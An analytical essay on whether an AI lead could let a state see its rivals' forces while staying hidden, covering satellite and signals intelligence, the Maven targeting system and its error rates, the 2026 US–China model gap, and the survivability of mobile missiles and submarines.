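# Intelligence Superiority from an AI Lead and the Strategic Transparency of Rivals

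## What strategic transparency means and why it might be decisive

A state is strategically transparent when another state knows its forces, plans, capabilities and weaknesses accurately and soon enough to act on that knowledge. Governments work hard to avoid this. Armies camouflage their vehicles, ministries encrypt their messages, and submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter attack mainly because they are so hard to find. Some writers have recently argued that artificial intelligence could remove much of this concealment. A state with an AI lead, meaning a period in which it can use markedly more capable AI than its rivals, might then learn their secrets while keeping its own. Whether it could go on to dominate them is a separate and harder question.

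### From raw information to a decision

Intelligence work starts with collection, the gathering of raw information, which agencies usually sort by source. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and other emissions, such as radar. Imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones. Human intelligence comes from agents, people who pass on information they have access to. Cyber collection means breaking into computers and copying what is there. Open-source intelligence draws on material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news, company records and commercial satellite images. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a chapter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a less obvious example, submarine movements that turn up in data from sonar built to locate fish.

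AI helps some kinds of intelligence collection much more than others. An intercepted phone call is useless until someone has transcribed it, translated it and noticed that it matters, and a satellite image is useless until someone has searched it. AI helps with signals and imagery mostly because software can go through everything, while analysts have time for only a fraction. American agencies already use machine learning this way on video and images. In cyber collection, AI can look for the flaw that lets an intruder in and can read the stolen files afterwards. In human intelligence, it mostly helps the security services trying to catch spies. According to CSIS, a service with facial recognition and enough stored footage can start from one picture of a suspected intelligence officer meeting a source and trace that officer's movements and contacts back over ten years. A senior CIA technology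 officer said in 2018 that in many places the local services no longer needed to follow the agency's people to know where they were.

Analysis follows collection and turns evidence into a judgement, and then someone with the authority to act makes a decision. The hunt for the men who poisoned the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny in 2020 shows how much of the work can be analysis. Christo Grozev, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, cross-referenced leaked phone metadata, flight records and Navalny's own memory of his travels to see whose movements followed his. One agent had switched on his phone near Navalny's hotel on the night of the poisoning. (Leaked phone records stretch the words "lawfully obtain" in the definition of open-source intelligence, but people in the field count the case as one of its triumphs.) No single record pointed to a poisoner, so Grozev had to match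 records against one another, a task that AI makes much easier.

AI can also fail at this step by inventing evidence. CSIS would welcome a system that digests ten years of a leader's speeches in ten minutes, but regards one that hallucinates preparations for a coup as exceedingly dangerous. Even a correct judgement may not lead to action. Israel had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before October 7, 2023, and did not prevent the attack.

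### What there is to know, and who knows it

Analysts distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is an existing fact that somebody is hiding, such as the number of warheads in a bunker or what a cabinet agreed last Tuesday. A mystery is a question that has no answer yet, such as whether the same cabinet will order an invasion next spring. A spy can steal a secret, but the most an observer can have of a decision that hasn't been made is a good estimate.

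Secrets differ in how AI might uncover them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, distinguishes "social secrets" from "technological secrets". A cabinet's deliberations on war plans are a social secret, protected both by security measures and by the difficulty of predicting what people will say and do. If AI became good enough at such prediction, it might in the extreme case reconstruct roughly what ministers said without anyone bugging the room. Technological secrets concern the physical world or mathematics, and anyone clever enough can discover them independently. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. A capable AI might likewise work out a rival's weapon design without stealing the blueprints.

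Neither route needs a spy, so both avoid most of the defences that states have built against spies. The technological route looks more solid, since independent rediscovery is common in science. For the social route, Pruet and colleagues rely on research showing that statistical methods predict many aspects of human behaviour, which is quite different from reconstructing one particular meeting. They list the robustness of secrecy among the open technical questions that AI developers should help answer.

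Transparency is mutual when both states can see what the other is doing, and one-sided when only one can. This difference can matter more than how much information is involved. Arms-control agreements are designed to create mutual transparency, because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may fear the worst and resort to preemption, striking first because it believes an attack is near. But Pruet and colleagues point out that a better view of the competition may also encourage adventurism, by making a government confident that it would win. That temptation is presumably strongest for a government that can see its rival without being seen.

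A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals, who cannot reverse it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the threshold at "complete world domination" in 2014, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition. A state could win a war, or get the better of its rivals in every negotiation for a decade, and still fall well short of that threshold.

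Among great powers, the chief obstacle to world domination is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect it by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which survive by moving and hiding. An enemy who could find all of them at once might attempt a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the weapons before anyone can use them. Because these forces rely on concealment more than almost any others, an advantage in intelligence can matter to world domination.

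### The argument in five premises

The claim that one-sided transparency is itself a decisive advantage needs all of the following to be true.

1. Coverage: sensors and data hold enough evidence about the rival.
2. Inference: AI turns that evidence into correct judgements.
3. Asymmetry: the rival can neither do the same nor restore its concealment in time.
4. Action: the leader's government believes the result and acts in time.
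5. Conversion: acting on it brings gains that the rival cannot reverse, despite nuclear weapons.

Modest doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Someone more confident in the argument might give each premise 95% and get about 77%.

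The premises also affect one another. Coverage and inference are partial substitutes, since a better analyst needs fewer traces, so someone who expects superhuman inference need not expect a sensor over every road. Asymmetry and action are in tension, because the longer a government takes to trust its machines' reports, the more time its rival has to catch up or hide. The intelligence can still have value if one premise fails. If only asymmetry failed, for example, the leader and its rival would each know a great deal about the other.

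### Who has held it

Versions of the argument are older than modern AI. In 1991 an American-led coalition, using precision-guided weapons and advanced surveillance and command systems, drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and the ground campaign took about 100 hours. Many officers concluded that near-total awareness of the battlefield was close. Lin (2025) quotes two of their predictions in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, said in October 1996 that in the first quarter of the twenty-first century it would become possible to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". In a 2001 book, Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected American forces to "see everything of military significance in the combat zone".

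Lin calls this ideal the "God's-eye view." The reasoning, as Lin describes it, is that a force that sees everything on the battlefield can hit what it sees, kill what it hits, and soon win. In terms of the five premises, it goes from coverage and inference straight to conversion. It assumes an enemy that does not respond and has no nuclear weapons. Iraq in 1991 was fairly close to such an enemy, so it is a poor basis for predictions about Russia or China. Fogleman's quarter-century ended in 2025, and strategists were still forecasting the transparent battlefield.

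More recent writers have applied the claim to nuclear forces and made AI central to it. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, wrote in 2021 that ubiquitous sensing combined with big-data analysis was making secure retaliatory forces vulnerable, perhaps including submarines and mobile missiles. Paul Bracken expected deep learning to deliver sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of what is where. James Johnson added that a state might then destroy a rival's deterrent without using nuclear weapons. Lin contrasts all three with Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data cannot be counted on to lift the fog of war and expects the hunted side to adapt.

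The boldest claims come from writers on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) draws on published statements to assemble a position it calls the "dominance doctrine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, thinks a lead of months could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors' position against the Aztecs, though they want states to deter such a bid rather than race for it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written more cautiously that a temporary lead could become a durable one. The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research, so that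 a small lead widens until nobody can close it, and the leader then uses its AI to invent weapons.

Intelligence plays a surprisingly small part in the dominance doctrine. The capabilities that Amadori and colleagues list run from bioweapons to drone swarms, and better sensors appear mainly as an aid to missile defence. One entry, "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy, would reduce transparency, and a rival that obtained them could use them to hide. Someone can therefore reject the transparency argument and still accept nearly all of the dominance doctrine. If a state could build weapons that nobody could resist, it might not need to read its rivals' plans first. According to the transparency argument, seeing what rivals are doing would be enough for a decisive advantage, even with weapons much like those that already exist.

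Skeptics tend to question particular steps in the argument. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, questions premise 4. He thinks AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared a force that cannot do so to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view bears on premise 5. Judging from earlier general-purpose technologies, they consider it rather unlikely that AI advances will turn quickly into military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite Ding and Dafoe, focus most on the size of the lead. Suppose AI improves through numbered capability levels. It is easy to believe that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but much less obvious that there is any level at which a state could dominate a rival one level behind.

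### How large the lead is in late 2026

The United States has the most capable AI models and China comes second, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated China's DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

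By autumn the gap looked smaller. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only one American model scored higher, at 58. A stronger American model followed in November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with the best public American model of 93 days earlier. He put the gap at 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. The gap grew by 29 days because 29 days had passed. A lead measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases something, so any single figure depends heavily on the date of measurement. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview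 with the Associated Press (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

The gap is wider in some of the areas that matter for espionage. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the best downloadable model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed American frontier. British and American government testers also found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was well below the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

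The gap in computing power is even wider. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu together. For intelligence work, this gap may matter more than a few months' lead in model quality. Reading every intercept and searching every image daily takes an enormous amount of computation, so a state with a slightly worse model and far fewer chips would have to leave most of them unexamined.

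These figures cast some doubt on premise 3. A lag of three to eight months suggests that a rival with enough chips could do by next summer much of what the leader can do this winter. A rival can also act effectively while it is behind. In the test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the lagging model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a follower can shorten the gap by stealing a model's weights or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one, and can slow the leader through sabotage. A rival can use decoys and dispersal even without good AI.

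Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to about May 2026, and equated the gap in ability with the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An analyst would notice that difference, but it seems unlikely to give one government a decisive intelligence advantage over another. Proponents of the argument can fairly reply that a lead of a few months would matter more if AI research began to accelerate itself, because three months could then hold as much progress as several years do now. That has not happened so far in 2026.

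All these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Pruet and colleagues think that advances made inside a small data centre could be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside. Premise 3 looks weak on the public figures. It would look much stronger if one state were holding back a model far better than any public one, and its rivals might have no way of finding out.

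## Turning signals, images and public data into located forces

Even a state with a large and secret AI lead could analyse only what its sensors had collected. Premise 1 of the transparency argument is that this material holds enough evidence about the rival. Conventional forces are a favourable case for the premise, because tanks, warships and air-defence radars are large, mostly metal and hard to use without moving them or switching them on.

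### From tasking to tracking

The work begins with tasking, which means deciding where to point each sensor and when. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American military and government, does this around the clock. In *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026), the agency's deputy director described a centre where intelligence officers and Space Force staff sit side by side, weigh competing requests and plan how to use the satellites.

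Once an image arrives, software searches it for anything that might matter. This step, called detection, is harder than airport face recognition. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, compared the two in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*. A traveller's face fills about 80% of the airport camera's picture, while the objects NGA looks for fill about 0.02% of a satellite image, and their owners are trying to hide them.

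The model then classifies each detected object by giving it a score for each possible label, such as jeep, truck or tank, and the system acts when a score crosses a threshold (Grossman and Goldman, *From Data to Victory*, 2026). Someone has to choose that threshold, and a lower one catches more real tanks but also mislabels more tractors as tanks.

Sensor fusion then combines sources. For example, most large civilian ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so software can match these broadcasts to the ships in a radar image and flag any ship without a match for a closer look. Neither source alone would have singled out that ship. Whitworth, who had worked in targeting for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that he always wants several overlapping sources before he accepts an identification.

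Tracking software links sightings of an object over time. If a truck leaves a depot at nine and a similar truck appears 30 kilometres away at ten, the software has to estimate whether they are the same truck. Frequent images make this easy. If there are long gaps between images, or several similar trucks go in and out of one tunnel, the software can assign one truck's history to another.

With enough tracks, analysts can work out what is normal for a place, its "pattern of life", and have software flag departures from it. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists both monitoring known behaviour at known locations and the much harder search for unknown behaviour at unknown locations. A barracks that usually has 60 vehicles in its yard and today has five deserves attention. Such a departure is good evidence that something has changed, but it seldom shows why. *Raven Sentry* describes an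 early American attempt to go beyond detecting changes, using an algorithm to predict where attacks would happen in Afghanistan.

### What each source reveals and misses

Optical satellites take ordinary photographs from orbit. The best commercial ones resolve details about 30 centimetres across, so a truck 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers roughly 40 pixels by 8. That is usually enough to tell a truck from a tank, but often not enough to tell one eight-wheeled truck from another. Sharper images tend to cover less ground. Optical satellites cannot photograph targets that are in darkness, under cloud or under a roof.

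Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Metal vehicles and ships stand out, but the image looks little like a photograph, which makes it harder to identify the type of vehicle. A moving vehicle may also appear smeared or in the wrong place.

Some satellites map radio emissions instead. Several receivers pick up the same transmission at slightly different moments, and the time differences give the transmitter's position. The method suits air-defence radars and jammers, whose signals often reveal their model as well as their location. It cannot locate a unit that keeps its transmitters off or communicates by buried cable.

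Public data can fill some of these gaps. Early on February 24, 2022, Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, and his students noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps near the Russian city of Belgorod, on a road to the Ukrainian border. They had already seen a commercial radar image of a Russian armoured unit in the area. The jam probably came from the phones of civilian drivers stuck at roadblocks, so it revealed the army's movement without the army transmitting anything. But such data is sparse where few people carry phones, and a ship's crew can switch off its transponder or broadcast a false position.

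All the satellites share the problem of revisit time, the gap between one look at a place and the next. Suppose a truck drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after a satellite has photographed it. Fifteen minutes later it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After six hours the radius is 240 kilometres and the area about 181,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Syria. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, which shrinks the search a great deal, but the area still grows roughly with the square of the gap. Companies and governments launch constellations of many satellites to shorten the gap, which even a model that reads each image perfectly cannot do.

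Markham has every reason to advertise NGA, but in May 2026 he acknowledged its limits. He said some people want to know everything all the time and think the agency already can, then added, "I wish that were true" (SpaceNews, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*).

### What the United States has in service

The best-known system for this work is Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its staff could watch. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, mention a case in which five people stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. (Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a book about the project.)

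The name Maven now covers two connected systems. NGA Maven is the computer vision that finds objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, puts those detections on a digital map with other data, including intercepted signals, and helps staff turn a detection into a target for a commander to approve. Manson counts about 179 data feeds. NATO acquired its own version in spring 2025 (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

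Use has grown quickly. By March 2026 NGA Maven had over 30,000 active users. A Pentagon official said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that the Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September. Another official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That count doesn't show how many targets the system identified correctly, or how many were buildings that planners had listed long before the war.

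Officials have also published figures for time saved:

| Claim | Year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% less time "in some cases" | 2026 | How long commands take to detect an object of interest, by their own reports |
| 80% less delay | 2025 | How long NGA's models take to process imagery |
| About 30% of basic analytic work | 2026 | The share that automated tools do |
| 60 minutes cut to 5 | 2025 | How long it takes to write a request for satellite collection |

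The claims from 2026 are Markham's, and those from 2025 come from Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. None of them came with a published test. The two 80% figures are different results, since a model could run five times faster without an analyst finding anything sooner. Markham also told Congress that NGA had delivered more than 325 million unclassified commercial images in 2025, the same number Whitworth had given for 2024, so one of the figures may have been reused from an earlier statement.

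Probasco (2024), an outside researcher, examined one of the efficiency claims more closely in *Building the Tech Coalition*, interviewing soldiers and contractors and watching the army's 18th Airborne Corps develop the Maven Smart System through live exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 and which many regard as the most efficient in American history. The result is impressive, but it comes from exercises in which nobody was trying very hard to disrupt the network.

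Some of the gain in such systems comes from putting data in one place, which doesn't require modern AI. In Iraq in 2007, the National Security Agency began combining intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground, and processing all of it there. Grossman and Goldman say this cut the time information took to reach soldiers from days or weeks to hours or even minutes. They also argue that a force needs a good enough model and a deep understanding of its data more than it needs the newest model. If they are right, a rival some months behind in AI could get most of the same benefit, which would weaken premise 3.

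Language models do a different job from computer vision. Manson says they speed up the steps that lead to a decision, rather than finding the targets in Iran. Citing her, GZERO Media (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. NGA has moved towards producing routine reports without people. In June 2025 Breaking Defense quoted Whitworth on a new label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), for products that no human had worked on. Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a newer tool that uses software agents, though that speed is so far only a goal.

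NGA depends on private companies for much of this. Markham said the agency has neither the time nor the expertise to build frontier models, and on May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI from OpenAI, Google and others on its classified networks. The government increasingly buys imagery from companies too. NGA buys commercial services that detect ships and monitor places for change, and *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the military has bought commercial pictures of China's fleet. A company that sells to Washington can usually sell to other governments too, and China has its own imaging satellites. Commercial imagery therefore adds much more to US coverage than to any US advantage over rivals.

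### How often the detections are right

NGA says it wants its models to match or beat people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. It doesn't publish how close they are, so outsiders have to rely on a few older numbers. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy in its first week of trials in the Middle East in late 2017. Special forces tried it in Somalia at about the same time, and more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus's account of Manson's book. The trials took place in different regions, and the two figures may also measure different things. A model can label most objects correctly in a set of test clips and still produce mostly false alerts in the field, where nearly everything it scans is harmless.

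Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow, according to 2024 Bloomberg figures cited in The Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Similarly, *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust.

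Today's models are probably much better than that. Their sensitivity to unfamiliar conditions is more worrying for premise 1, because war produces so many. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. The Americans responded by collecting more satellite images and having the models retrained overnight, and by May 2022 they were regularly passing locations to the Ukrainians, with a record of 267 in one day. So the problem can be fixed with fresh examples. But training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and a state that has never fought its rival has few pictures of the rival's forces at war. Manson reports that when the Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms for drones and trained them on Chinese ships, they could only sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

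Algorithms can detect what people miss, but even correct detections can mislead. During one raid in Somalia, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom every human observer had missed. In Syria in 2019, on the night American forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tells the story of Barakat, a farm worker who says he was being driven home from an olive press. The strike killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection was no evidence of who was inside.

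Shabibi's companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), reports no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so there is little evidence either way.

### Why a good detector still gives mostly false reports

Even an excellent detector is unreliable when its targets are rare. Suppose a country has 200 missile launchers among 2 million similar trucks, and a detector for optical images catches 95% of the launchers. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects it wrongly reports, is 0.1%. The detector will find 190 launchers but also wrongly report about 2,000 ordinary trucks, so only about 9% of its reports will be true.

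If analysts add a radar detector with the same rates and count only the trucks that both detectors report, the rates multiply, provided the detectors' errors are independent. The chance of catching a launcher falls from 0.95 to 0.95², or about 0.90, and the chance of a false alarm falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. That leaves about 180 true reports and two false ones, a list that a general could act on, although either detector alone would be nearly useless.

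This result depends on the two detectors making independent errors. A decoy with the right shape and a metal skin can fool both the camera and the radar, and a crane on the same chassis as the target may do so by accident. The table shows how the result changes as the detectors share more of their errors.

| Detectors | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical only | 190 | 2,000 | 9% |
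| Optical and radar, independent errors | 180 | 2 | 99% |
| Optical and radar, one false alarm in ten shared | 180 | about 200 | 47% |
| Optical and radar, all false alarms shared | 180 | 2,000 | 8% |

In the last row, the radar drops ten launchers from the searcher's list and removes no false alarms. Even when only a tenth of the false alarms are shared, most entries on the list are wrong.

The 95% detection rate is also optimistic. If each detector caught 60% of launchers, the figure Bloomberg gave for Maven and tanks, requiring both to agree would find 72 of the 200. At the 30% Bloomberg gave for snow, it would find 18.

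Knowing where to look helps more than a modest improvement in the detector. If tracking and patterns of life showed that only 20,000 of the trucks ever went near a launcher base, the optical detector alone would produce 190 true reports and about 20 false ones. That is a strong reason to watch a rival for years in peacetime. But narrowing the search this way works only while the launchers follow their usual patterns, which would be likely to change in a crisis.

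### What AI speeds up, and what it leaves as it was

Analysts' time, the bottleneck that AI removes, is getting tighter. NGA's present director expects the agency's data intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*).

Some of the pressure moves to the people who check the machine's work. The army hopes units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. In a cell of 20 people who did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. One officer described his part to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", and she thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Computing power is another constraint. Harper reports that the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so US intelligence agencies benefit only partly from America's huge lead in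 computing capacity.

Faster analysis doesn't bring a satellite overhead any sooner. The collection request that now takes five minutes to write must still wait for a satellite pass, and for clear skies if the satellite is optical. Better AI can make better use of existing sensors, for instance by using a radio intercept to trigger a radar image of the same spot, but it cannot recover what happened under a roof or between passes if no sensor recorded it.

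Access may matter most. Maven was developed through use in Somalia, Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, where American drones could circle for hours. In a war with China, the United States could not count on controlling the air and would rely much more on satellites, which are harder to shoot down or jam than drones. Russia and China have prepared for that too, and Markham's testimony lists their electronic warfare systems, anti-satellite missiles and directed-energy weapons. Against a great power, premise 1 looks sound for bases, ships in open water and anything that transmits. It looks much weaker for trucks and small units deep inside the country, and would weaken further with every satellite lost.

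## Whether submarines and mobile missiles can still hide

Finding 90% of a rival's tanks would give a state a great advantage in a conventional war, but if it found 90% of the rival's nuclear missiles, the other 10% could still destroy its largest cities. Nuclear forces are therefore the hardest and most important test of premise 1. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks and, like the United States, others on submarines that can stay underwater for months.

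### The case that protection is wearing thin

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that submarines and mobile missiles are becoming vulnerable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), their summary in International Security, argues that states protect nuclear weapons by hardening them in silos and bunkers, by concealing them and by having many of them. Arms reductions, it argues, have weakened the protection that numbers gave, and technology is making hardening and concealment less effective.

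More accurate warheads have made hardened silos less safe. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 it had about a 90% chance. At 90%, an attacker that aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 standing, and one that aimed two at each would leave about two, if the warheads fail independently. The attacker can keep improving its odds by adding warheads because it knows where every silo is, although the defender may launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

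Extra warheads are little use against a missile that the attacker hasn't found. Lieber and Press argue that concealed forces are becoming easier to find because of better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster processing of the data they collect. After analysing how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads, they judged its mobile missiles vulnerable. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the trend but thinks readers may get an exaggerated impression of it. Lieber and Press concede in a footnote to the full article that the North Korean results don't apply directly to countries as big as Russia and China. The evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War. The case is strong for silos and small countries, but much less complete for the hidden forces of the great powers, which anyone seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have to disarm.

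### Hunting launchers on the road

Skeptics usually start with the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against the trucks that carried and fired Iraq's Scud missiles but could not confirm destroying any of them.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that the Scud hunt is a misleading precedent. The United States had barely studied where the Scuds hid before the war began. Scud crews received orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, so it is easier to move and harder to detect. Pilots took few risks to stop an inaccurate missile with a conventional warhead. They were also dropping conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to the target than a nuclear warhead does.

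Most of this is persuasive, but a nuclear state could use landlines and couriers too. Long and Green reply that its crews would then be isolated and slow to retaliate. A government that feared for its whole arsenal might accept those drawbacks.

Evidence suggests that American efforts to find Soviet mobile missiles had some success. In July 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to target them. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, any of which might use a radio. If a crew regularly reported that it was at "Location XYZ", and American eavesdroppers had decrypted the messages and matched that name to a particular forest clearing, the next such message would reveal the launcher's position. A Russian officer, citing the Western press, later wrote that intercepts had revealed the location of the SS-24, a missile carried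 by train.

Nobody outside the government knows how well the programme worked, because censors blacked out two pages about it in the National Security Agency's own history. The history does give the goal, which was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. Destroying that many would reduce the damage from a war already under way, but it would not disarm the Soviet Union.

Finding a launcher is also useful only if the attacker can hit it before it moves away. If the launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour, the area to search grows from 314 square kilometres after ten minutes to 11,310 after an hour. If it is confined to a single road, the stretch to search grows only in proportion to time, from 20 kilometres after ten minutes to 120 after an hour.

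*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) puts the flight time of a long-range ballistic missile at 20 to 40 minutes. After a 30-minute flight, the launcher could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres, or along a 60-kilometre stretch if it kept to one road. The paper estimates that the attacker would need between several and a dozen warheads for each launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could choose between roads or drive off them. At three dozen warheads per launcher, attacking 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

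AI could shorten the time between taking an image and ordering a launch, but the missile would still take as long to arrive, and the target could move in the meantime. Sending the missile the target's new position in flight would solve much of this problem. The United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the signal.

Continuous surveillance is the other way to limit the area where a mobile missile could be. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that optical satellites can see the ground only about 30% of the time over land, so continuous surveillance requires radar. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that keeping a given area in view 75% of the time, at one-metre resolution, would take 88 radar satellites at roughly $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to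 $10 million.

Small satellites are much cheaper than large ones, but each surveys only about a hundredth of the area. Matching the 88 large ones would take some 8,800 small ones, at $44 billion to $88 billion before launch costs. The price of covering a square kilometre has therefore fallen by half at most, ignoring inflation. A superpower could afford this, but it would still have to tell missile launchers from ordinary trucks, and even a 0.1% false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real targets.

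### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

The best historical evidence for the transparency argument is the US Navy's success in following Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Lieber and Press write that in some periods the Navy trailed every one that the Soviet Union deployed.

The method depended on how sound travels in the ocean. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between, so they can stay inside it and travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The United States laid a network of underwater microphones, called SOSUS, to listen to this layer. Soviet submarines of the time carried short-range missiles and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of America. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, and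 a quieter American submarine then followed it, sometimes for the whole patrol. Long and Green report that American submarines collided with the ones they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone.

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began evading SOSUS by keeping missile submarines close to home. Its new Delta-class submarines carried missiles with enough range to reach America from these waters, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. These areas, known as bastions, were also too shallow for the deep layer that SOSUS relied on. The Americans responded with ships towing long lines of microphones, temporary sensor networks and taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt comfortable that the navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

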